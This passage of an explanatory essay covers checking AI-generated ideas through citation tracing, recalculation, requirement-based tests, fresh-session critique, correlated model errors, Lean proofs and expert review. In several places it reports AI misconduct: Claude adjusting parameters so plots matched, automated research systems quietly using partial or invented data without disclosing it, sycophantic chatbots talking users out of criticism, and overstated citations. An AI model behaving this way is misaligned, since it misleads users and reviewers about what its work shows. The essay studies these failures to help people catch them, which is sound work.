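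3. Write the shortest and plainest version possible, link to the plan and the data, and politely ask other people for feedback.

The post tells users to decide beforehand how much weight to give a chatbot's opinion, which turns the opinion into a small test fixed in advance. Otherwise they can welcome a favourable answer and dismiss a critical one. The post also warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may well talk the user out of accepting it, as the bakery owner's did.

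The prompt suggested for the first step mentions that some people have fooled themselves with chatbots, which could make a model harsh about every project. If the model would criticise 90% of sound projects and 95% of unsound ones, its criticism would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, making it very weak evidence that a project is unsound. Users can partly check for this by running the same prompt on a project they know is sound.

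In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected to the second step, which the post says an idea needs to "qualify as science". Scientists also do observational studies, build equipment, fit curves to data and explain results that others have already found, often without a hypothesis or experiment of their own. Steiner considers public preregistration a virtue but not a requirement, and worried that readers would feel the standards existed only to win an argument against them. Under Steiner's alternative, which is hardly easier, people who claim an advance should know the state of the art in the field and do the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists, for example by comparing its predictions with existing data.

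In reply, eggsyntax conceded most of this but argued that readers who have fooled themselves would use any exception to decide that their own idea didn't need a testable prediction. Many of the supposed breakthroughs eggsyntax had read were descriptions too vague to test.

Steiner is right about how science works, though eggsyntax's advice is probably what these readers need. They disagree less when an idea makes a claim about the world. Someone who only explains existing results can still write down what the explanation rules out, then check it against data they haven't seen. Pure mathematics is an exception, as the post notes, because a proof takes the place of an experiment.

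### Choosing which idea to test first

A chatbot can suggest ten explanations in less time than it takes to test one, so untested ideas can pile up quickly. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers. Producing ideas faster won't help much if testing is the slow step. *Could AI slow science?* compares this kind of mistake to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

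According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), experiments remain slow and expensive, so scientists are unlikely to test an AI's hypothesis without a good reason to expect something from it. A rough way to rank ideas for testing is to multiply the chance that each is true by what it would be worth, then divide by the cost of the test.

| Idea | Chance it is true | Worth per year if true | Hours to test | Expected worth per hour of testing |
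|---|---|---|---|---|
| An online map shows the wrong opening hours | 5% | £3,000 | 0.1 | £1,500 |
| The price rise put customers off | 40% | £5,000 | 2 | £1,000 |
| A delivery service would bring in new customers | 15% | £20,000 | 60 | £50 |

The map listing idea comes first even though it is the least likely to be true, because checking it takes six minutes. The delivery service has the highest expected value (£3,000 a year) but comes last, because testing it first would delay the other two by 60 hours. If the owner plans to test all three, this order loses him the least money while he waits.

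The numbers are guesses, so the difference between £1,500 and £1,000 means little, but £1,000 would still be well above £50 even if the guesses were far off. The method also assumes that the tests are equally good and that the owner would act on the results. If he has already signed a contract for the delivery service, testing whether the service would pay is worth very little until the contract comes up for renewal.

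## Checks you can run without an expert

The bakery owner would need 60 hours to test whether a delivery service would make money, but he can find out in minutes whether the figures behind the suggestion are real and add up. Quick checks like these can catch many wrong answers before you start a long test or ask an expert for a favour, but they can't show that an idea is right.

### Whether people check, and whether it helps

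*Chat but Verify*, a Penn State study by Liao and Sundar, tested whether a fact-checking button makes people trust a chatbot less when it is wrong. The 477 participants thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and got false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy for treating cancer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence, a third could click it if they wished, and a fourth had neither icon nor button.

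McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found false information more credible when the assistant was chattier. An icon alone had no effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and nearly half of those who had the option did.

The study shows that the button raised doubt, but not that it helped people tell true answers from false ones. Every answer was false, so anyone who became more suspicious for any reason looked like a better judge. The study needed some true answers too, to test whether people who clicked the button still believed those.

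In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, three correct and three deliberately wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Eighty-two people looked at ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none, so checking seemed to be more a personal habit than a response to doubtful answers.

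Consulting another AI predicted getting more questions right, but the link was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. A second AI therefore seems to have helped people accept good answers more than catch bad ones. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict getting more questions right.

The researchers picked questions on which search results mislead people, so the result for web searches is less discouraging than it sounds. One question was which global investment firm had committed to a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had, but a search turned up investment firms that had done something similar in other years and other kinds of companies that had invested in 2025. Someone who stopped at a partial match could easily have taken it as confirmation of the chatbot's wrong answer, BlackRock. A search helps only if the person checks every condition in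 the claim.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Looking up a cited page takes a minute or two and can show that the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

Invented links have become fairly rare in assistants that search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1–2% of the cited links were invented. An earlier paper, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), found 3–13% among ten mostly older systems. A "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate.

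Academic references are much riskier than links. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of the references they produced were invalid, depending on the model. It also found that letting the models search online made no consistent difference.

A dead link may have once worked, since pages move and websites close. Rao and colleagues looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page existed, and the copy may be enough to check the AI's claim. If it has none, the AI probably made the link up, although the archive is incomplete. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs this check, the share of confirmed dead links in their answers fell below 1%.

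A working link is only weak evidence for the claim beside it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. The leading models' links worked at least 94% of the time and usually led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to them. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

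Those figures may overstate the problem. The researchers' software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some it may not have been meant to cover. A language model then judged whether the cited page supported them. Amani and colleagues found that many claims were supported by another page the assistant had cited or retrieved. But at least 15–20% had no support in any retrieved page, and these claims were less accurate on average. An unsupported claim may still be true, so it makes sense to look for a better source before rejecting it.

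The hardest error to notice is when the AI cites a real source but exaggerates what it found. In April 2026, Claude told the researcher Sam Illingworth that a paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper, which analysed poems about environmental change and did not study memory. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes overclaiming, such as reporting a correlation as a cause, as the more recent problem. It suggests asking the AI for the exact sentence behind each claim and then checking for it in the source, because the AI can invent the quotation too.

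It helps to search the page for the figure or an unusual word in the claim, then read the whole paragraph. The reader can check whether the sentence concerns the same quantity, group of people and period as the claim, and whether anyone measured a cause or only noticed that two things went together. If the page repeats a figure from another source, the reader needs to trace it back to whoever measured it.

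Checking the sources an AI cites can't reveal evidence it left out. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. People who open only the cited pages see just what one search engine found and one model selected. Searching for the opposite claim takes another minute and partly corrects for this.

### Redoing the numbers

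Suppose the chatbot tells the bakery owner that a delivery service would earn £20,000 a year. He asks how it got the figure, and it replies that he could make 25 deliveries a day, 200 days a year, at a profit of £4 each.

He first redoes the calculation with the units written in: 25 deliveries per day × 200 days per year × £4 per delivery = £20,000 per year. The units cancel and the total is right. If the £4 had been the profit on a week's orders from one customer, the units would not have cancelled, and he would have seen the mistake without knowing anything about deliveries.

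Next he tries a limiting case, an extreme input for which he knows roughly what the answer should be. If nobody ordered anything, he would still have to pay a driver, so he should lose money. But the chatbot's formula gives a profit of zero, which means it leaves out the driver's pay. Paying a driver £13 an hour for five hours a day comes to £13,000 over 200 days, which reduces the profit to £7,000.

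He can also check the inputs against something he knows. The shop recorded 8,000 purchases in eight weeks, or about 143 a day, so 25 deliveries a day would mean 17% more orders, which is ambitious but not absurd.

Recalculating catches arithmetic slips, mixed-up units and missing terms, but not bad inputs. The £4 and the 25 deliveries are still guesses. A spreadsheet is better for the recalculation than the chatbot that did the original sum.

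### Testing code against the requirement

Suppose a shop owner wants his till to take 10% off orders of £20 or more, but an AI writes a program that takes 10% off orders over £20. He asks the AI to test its work. It reads its own code and writes three tests: an order of £25 gets the discount, an order of £15 doesn't, and an order of £20 doesn't. All three pass, but the third is wrong because it requires the program to charge full price for a £20 order, which should get the discount.

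Tests need to be based on the requirement, and preferably written before anyone has seen the code. The owner would naturally test "£20 or more" with orders of £19.99, £20 and £20.01, and the £20 order would fail. He doesn't need to know how to program. He can work out by hand what result each input should give, put the inputs and results in a table, and ask the AI to turn the table into tests. He should keep his own copy of the table where the AI can't edit it.

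The most useful inputs are usually the boundaries in the requirement, followed by awkward cases such as an empty order, a refund or the same item entered twice. A real order from last month with a known total is also a good test. He can check the tests themselves by breaking the program on purpose, for instance by changing £20 to £50. If every test still passes, the tests are not checking the discount.

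Asking a fresh session to write tests from the requirement alone is a reasonable shortcut. The tests then aren't based on the faulty code, but the same model may misread the requirement in the same way twice.

A failed test is one of the clearest signs of failure these checks can produce, because it shows the exact input that went wrong. Either the program or the expected result is wrong, and the owner can work out which by hand. Passing tests cover only the cases he thought of, and they won't reveal that he asked for the wrong discount.

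### Asking for criticism in a fresh session

When a claim can't be looked up or run, people can ask an AI to find its faults, in a fresh session with memory off and no hint of whose idea it is. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* also suggests asking for a short summary first, to check whether the model has understood the idea. The post warns that the new chatbot may start to agree too, once a long discussion has revealed what the user hopes to hear, so it is safer to end the session after one reply.

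In one test, having a model review its work in a fresh session helped little, if at all. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. The same model found an average of 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% in the original session. The fresh reviews raised slightly fewer false alarms, but the overall difference could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the complaints in the fresh reviews matched no planted error, although some may have been about real faults in the original work.

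Those results are rough, because Song used software to match complaints to errors and could not verify the records of the same-model reviews. The experiment also did not test the main reason for starting a new session, which is to avoid sycophancy. Nobody in the original sessions had spent an hour defending a favourite idea, so the model had little to be sycophantic about. A new session may well help more when the user has done so.

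If a model's reviews miss most errors, a review that finds none is poor evidence that an answer is right. Users can measure how well the model catches errors before relying on it. They take 20 answers they know to be right, put a serious error in ten of them, and have the model review all 20. Suppose it flags six of the ten faulty answers and three of the ten sound ones. A faulty answer is then twice as likely as a sound one to be flagged (60% against 30%) and 0.57 times as likely to pass (40% against 70%). If a new answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, a flag raises that chance to 33% and a pass lowers it to about 13%.

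Twenty answers give only a crude estimate, but it is enough to show that neither verdict is conclusive. The user can also write this estimate down before reading the reply. The specific objections are often more useful than the verdict, because the user can check each one by another method.

### Asking a different model

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so they are not independent checks on one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

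Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

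A second check helps less when both checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of errors, so each misses a share *q* = 0.2. If their misses are independent, both miss *q*² = 0.04, or 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). The added term is the covariance, which is the extra share that both miss because they fail on the same cases.

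| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Errors that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 |
| 0.21 (the average among ten judges built from smaller open models) | 7 |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 13 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 |

With a correlation of 0.56, the second checker catches only 7 of the 20 errors that the first one missed, instead of the 16 it would catch if the two missed errors independently. Hossain and colleagues measured this correlation on choices between two responses, so it is only a rough guide to how often models overlook the same mistake in a report.

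Choosing a less similar model helps only if that model is also good. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of smaller open models. But the majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. Two recent models from one company are probably the worst pair. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), models had to find the step where an agent went wrong, and two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with OpenAI's older models.

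When Song tested reviewers on planted errors, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two fresh reviews by Claude. That mixed pair was among the better ones, and others found as few as 45%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the 150 errors.

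Agreement is even harder to interpret when a question has no single right answer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) put 15 such cases to 16 models and calculated that their answers were about as varied as those of 1.7 independent advisers. Repeated answers from one model to the same case scored 1.4. If five chatbots all like a business idea, that is closer to one opinion than to five.

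Asking a second model the original question works better than asking it to judge the first model's answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems, then compared ways of picking one. When the model scored its own solutions, its choice was right 30% of the time. Picking the answer that a panel of separately trained models reached most often was right 57% of the time, the highest rate possible with those solutions.

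On 6 of 198 science questions, all four models on the panel gave the same wrong answer. In one case, they confused kilojoules per mole with kilojoules per gram, an error anyone might have caught by writing out the units.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A machine-checked proof is the strongest check available for the few questions it suits. In Lean, a person or an AI writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof and shows where it failed. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the writing is or how often its author has been wrong.

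In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Lean's community ran several independent checks and certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

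Formal checking also finds mistakes that experts have missed. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

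Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Lean gives no error message if it doesn't. For example, a theorem about every number greater than 5 and less than 3 is true only because there are no such numbers. In Lean's main library, Mathlib, dividing by zero gives zero, so a claim about ratios can be true or false just because of that convention if its author forgot to exclude zero. An author can also leave a placeholder where a step should be, or add the conclusion as an extra axiom. Both are easier to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

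For a famous problem, someone other than the prover may already have written the formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared. Loeffler and Stoll had no proof, so they had no reason to adjust the statement to fit one. To rely on a proof of their statement, a mathematician has to understand the statement and its definitions, but not the millions of lines of proof.

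When an AI writes both the formal statement and the proof for a new problem, nobody has checked that the statement matches the problem. Google DeepMind's Aletheia gave correct solutions to misread versions of 50 Erdős problems, and Lean would accept a correct proof of a misread problem. A non-expert can paste the formal statement alone into a fresh AI session, ask what it means in plain words, and compare the reply with the original question. This check is weak because it also relies on an AI, but it can reveal an obvious mismatch.

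Proofs about software have similar limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided they run in a single thread and the input is no larger than a set size. The proof rules out these errors for far more inputs than ordinary tests could ever cover. But it doesn't cover larger inputs or multiple threads, or show that the programs give the right results.

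Sometimes the proof covers a model of the program rather than the program people use. Lean's website describes how Amazon checks Cedar, its software for deciding who may access what. Engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean. Only tests connect that proof to the real code, by running the model and the code on the same inputs to see whether they behave alike.

No proof can tell the physiotherapist whether bad sleepers heal more slowly, because that depends on patients and not on definitions.

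### One answer, checked

Suppose the physiotherapist asks an assistant whether anyone has studied sleep and recovery, and gets the answer below, with a link. The study is made up for this example, and the answer contains one planted error.

> A study followed 120 people with sprained ankles. The 40 who slept less than six hours a night took 35 days on average to return to sport, compared with 28 days for the others. After allowing for injury severity, poor sleep delayed recovery by seven days. If your clinic treats 240 sprains a year, about 80 of those patients will sleep badly, so better sleep could save 560 days of recovery.

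The link leads to a paper on the right subject. The physiotherapist searches the paper for "35 days" and finds the sentence, with the same two averages and the same numbers of patients, at which point many people would stop checking.

The arithmetic is also correct. A third of 240 is 80, and 80 × 7 is 560. But redoing it shows that the plain difference between the groups, 35 − 28 = 7 days, is the same as the figure the answer gives after allowing for severity. That is odd, because people with worse sprains probably sleep worse because they are in more pain, so allowing for severity ought to have changed the figure.

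The physiotherapist goes back to the paper and searches for "severity". Two sentences below the averages, the researchers report that the difference fell to two days once they allowed for severity, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 5. The assistant had given the unadjusted difference and described it as adjusted. With the right figure, the estimated saving is about 160 days a year instead of 560, and there may be no saving at all.

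The other checks probably wouldn't have caught this. A critic in a fresh session might have asked whether the bad sleepers had worse injuries, but the answer seemed to have dealt with that already. A second model without access to the paper could only have judged whether seven days sounded plausible, which it does. There was also no code to run or proof to check.

The sleep idea could still be right, but it has much less support than the answer claimed. The physiotherapist also now knows to record how bad each injury was when pulling the files of slow and normal healers. Otherwise, the clinic's own records could produce the same misleading seven-day figure.

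## Getting an expert to review the idea

Suppose the physiotherapist has compared the clinic's files and found more bad sleepers among the slow healers, even after matching for injury severity. An expert might still notice at once that staff may ask about sleep mainly when a patient isn't recovering, in which case the files of slow healers would mention bad sleep more often even if everyone slept equally well.

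Non-experts have trouble finding hidden assumptions like this one, because nothing in the sources or the arithmetic looks wrong. They also can't easily tell whether an idea is new, or whether it would matter if true. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the physics professor Schwartz describes writing a paper with Claude. After three days the paper looked professional, but Schwartz then discovered that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match, and that a serious error at the beginning undermined all the later results. Someone who didn't know the physics would probably have stopped at the professional-looking draft.

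### A flawed test in a published physics paper

Experts can miss hidden assumptions too. The physicist Stephen Hsu believes he published the first theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he describes how GPT-5 proposed the idea and how he used separate models to generate and verify each step. The article then passed peer review at *Physics Letters B*.

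In ordinary quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's state. Physicists call this linearity, and some have proposed nonlinear versions. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether those versions can agree with relativity. GPT-5's test was to move time forward slightly at one place and then at a distant one, and to repeat this in the opposite order. Both orders should give the same result if the theory agrees with relativity.

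Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, showed that the test detects something else.

| | Rule uses one point at a time | Rule combines distant points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear theory | Passes | Fails |

Whether a theory passes depends on its column, not its row. One nonlinear theory that passes allows signals faster than light, as the physicists Gisin and Polchinski had shown 35 years earlier. Hsu recognises that this theory passes if operations at distant points don't interfere with each other, but argues that nonlinear change would make them interfere. Oppenheim calls this argument unwarranted. Diósi (2026), in a *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, calls it incorrect and offers a proof that the theory satisfies the condition.

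Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, also found that step unproved but was less critical of the rest. Kajuri thought the central idea neat and valued the finding that a newer nonlinear theory, designed to avoid faster-than-light signals, fails the test. But GPT-5 had missed a 1999 paper suggesting that the formalism breaks down in realistic cases. Hsu replied that this problem concerns changes over large distances in time, while the test needs only tiny ones. Kajuri asked one of the 1999 paper's authors, who said that the problem affects the tiny ones too. Hsu then suggested that an approximate version might still work, which Kajuri found plausible.

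Hsu also defended the project to Oppenheim, pointing out that researchers still propose nonlinear theories and that physicists rarely rule out a whole class of them. But most later opinion is against the paper. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, think Oppenheim and Diósi rebutted Hsu's analysis.

In the first version of a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025), Oppenheim considered the paper unnecessary but had no reason to think it wrong. Oppenheim found the larger problem only on a closer reading. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed it when asked to review the paper, though GPT-5.1 agreed with the objection once Oppenheim explained it. Hsu had warned about such errors, comparing AI to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve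 Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

### An enzyme that others already knew about

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for such an enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but the researchers had not determined what it does. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic credited earlier research with identifying the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the repeats and their possible significance.

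Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for years. He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" (carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He had also given Claude unpublished drafts that described the system. *The New York Times* reviewed his records, which seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved in his research (reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

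Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people with prior knowledge guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic could be right about the published literature, and Mestre could also be right about who found the system first. A literature search can't find work that nobody has published, but a specialist may have heard about it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *Times* that many people in the field knew of these systems. General expertise was not enough. According to a researcher quoted by Scripps News, four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's report were senior molecular biologists. To find out whether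 an idea is new, it's better to ask someone who works on that exact subject and talks to others who do.

The dispute does not count against the finding itself. Two groups noticing the same pattern makes it more likely to be real, though their agreement is weaker evidence if Mestre's work influenced Anthropic's search. Outside experts told CNN that the result was preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

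Anyone who hopes to publish or patent an idea should decide what to reveal before sending it to a reviewer or a chatbot. They can ask the reviewer not to paste it into an AI system without permission.

### Choosing a reviewer

Someone who needs an expert can't fully judge the expert's reasoning. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can still choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. Most of these also help in choosing a reviewer, but some work badly when an AI supplied the argument.

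Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether one happens on the day an astronomer named. The physiotherapist could check whether larger studies later confirmed a researcher's findings. A user can judge an AI this way too if they have kept a log of its checked answers, but a good record at finding facts is weak evidence that an AI's new theories of healing are right.

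A reviewer's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The physiotherapist should be wary of a reviewer who sells sleep trackers, and of a friend who wants to be encouraging. A chatbot has no money at stake, but its training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users.

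If someone has a stake in the outcome, that is a reason to check their argument, not to dismiss it. In the physics dispute, Woit remarks in *Theoretical Physics Slop* that Hsu is an AI entrepreneur with a motive to promote AI's abilities. But Fedida and Kent have a reason to welcome objections to Hsu's paper, because they are developing their own nonlinear theory.

*Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* notes that academic rank, research training and grants don't predict who reviews papers well. A background in statistics or epidemiology does predict better-rated reviews, according to *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*. For the sleep idea, a junior researcher who has analysed patient records may review it better than a famous professor of sports medicine.

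Judging experts by how they argue is least reliable when one side is an AI. Goldman suggests that if one expert rebuts every point and the other can't respond, the first probably knows more, though he warns that a quick, smooth speaker may just be a practised debater. A chatbot can produce a rebuttal to almost anything in seconds. If the physiotherapist keeps pasting a reviewer's criticisms into the chat, the chatbot will outlast the reviewer whether or not the idea is right.

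Other philosophers object that applying tests like Goldman's properly takes expertise, for instance to know which track record is relevant. This is a serious problem when deciding which of two experts to believe, but it matters less when deciding whom to ask for a review, because the wrong reviewer can often name the right one.

### Writing the request

A reviewer with one page and one question can answer in minutes. By comparison, the reviewers in one trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) took nearly two hours on average to review a full manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The physiotherapist might write:

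> The claim is that, after ankle sprains of similar severity, people who sleep badly in the first week take longer to recover. A chatbot suggested the idea and helped me find the one study I have, which I read myself. It reports a two-day delay that could be due to chance. I also compared the files of 20 slow healers with those of 20 patients who healed at the usual speed, matched for severity. By my own count, bad sleep appeared in 13 of the slow healers' files and 6 of the others. The weakest step is that I took the information about sleep from staff notes, which nobody wrote for research. Could the way we keep notes produce this difference by itself? Whatever your answer, what is the strongest reason to think the idea is wrong?

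The physiotherapist can still say which step seems weakest, even without having realised that staff may question slow healers more often. In Hsu's paper, that step would have been the claim that nonlinear change makes distant operations interfere. Oppenheim, Diósi and Kajuri all objected to it.

A request for expert review should describe how the idea was checked as well as what the checks found. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, gave two automated research systems a task with a known answer. Both systems often used only part of a dataset, or made up new data, without disclosing this in their final reports. A reviewer who saw only the reports could hardly have noticed. If an AI did the analysis, the request should offer the full record of its steps, including failed attempts.

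Reviewers who know what the AI contributed know where to look for errors. Otherwise, they may assume that someone who writes fluently about a method understands it, and that someone who cites a paper has read it. The acknowledgements in Hsu's paper mention using AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". Hsu described GPT-5's larger role openly in a separate article, and Oppenheim credits him for that, but someone who read only the paper would not know that the main idea came from a model.

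There is some evidence that specific questions help reviewers. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial each assessed one manuscript, using an online tool that took them through the main points a report should cover. They judged 6.39 of nine points correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process. They had also completed a training module, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement. The study also measured whether reports were complete, not whether they were right. According to a Cochrane review of studies, emailing reviewers a reminder to use a checklist probably makes little or no difference.

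The last line of the request makes criticism feel like a favour. People who ask "What do you think?" often get polite answers, especially from friends and colleagues.

### Why two reviewers should answer separately

Goldman shows that a second expert, like a second test, adds evidence only if their mistakes are at least partly independent of the first expert's. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of sound ideas and 20% of unsound ones. One approval raises an idea's chance of being sound from 20% to 50%, and a second, independent approval raises it to 80%.

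But if the second reviewer knows the first one's verdict and agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not the idea is sound, the second approval adds no evidence. The chance that the idea is sound stays at 50%, however eminent the second reviewer is.

The physiotherapist should therefore write to the two reviewers separately and not tell either what the other thinks. It also helps if they have different expertise, such as sleep research and the analysis of patient records. If they disagree, the physiotherapist can send each the other's objection, without the name, and ask for a response.

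If two experts review the idea, neither should see the AI's assessment until they have answered. Experts are prone to automation bias too, and if both read the same confident paragraph from an AI, they may overlook the same flaw. The AI's arguments can go in a second message for the reviewers to criticise.

### How many errors reviewers find

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the BMJ. More than 600 reviewers took part. On average, they found 2.58 of the errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly three in ten. Some reviewers received training between papers, but it helped only slightly.

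The most frequently reported error was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper, so the average probably understates what they could have found.

*Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* describes several experiments with planted errors in which no reviewer found all the errors and some found none. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers caught only a fifth of the missing or inadequate information in reports of randomised trials.

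More reviewers find more errors, but the returns diminish. If every reviewer had a 30% chance of finding any given error, two would find 51% of errors and five would find 83%. But some errors are harder to find than others. If half the errors had a 50% chance of being noticed and the other half 10%, the average would still be 30%, but five reviewers would find only 69%, and they would miss most of the hard ones. A reviewer with a different specialty might find those more easily than a sixth reviewer with the same specialty.

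Approval from a single reviewer is weak evidence that an idea has no serious flaw. Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of containing one, and the reviewer would notice it 30% of the time. If the reviewer reports no problem, the chance of a flaw falls only to 32% (0.28 / 0.88). If marking the weakest step doubled the reviewer's chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that one remains after approval would fall to 21%.

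AI reviewers don't yet seem to be a good substitute for an expert. In *Major revision, minor accountability*, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had four models review 200 recently published papers. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every paper, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for only minor revisions to most. When the researchers had another model plant an error in each paper, most of the reviews missed it. The study didn't check whether the models' other criticisms were justified, so some of GPT-5.6 Sol's rejections may have been reasonable.

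An AI review can still be useful before an expert sees the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional AI review of their 2026 submissions and promised not to store the papers or train models on them.

### Reviewers have too much to read

Demand for review is growing quickly at STOC. By November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions, while the two previous editions had drawn about 800. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five papers, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

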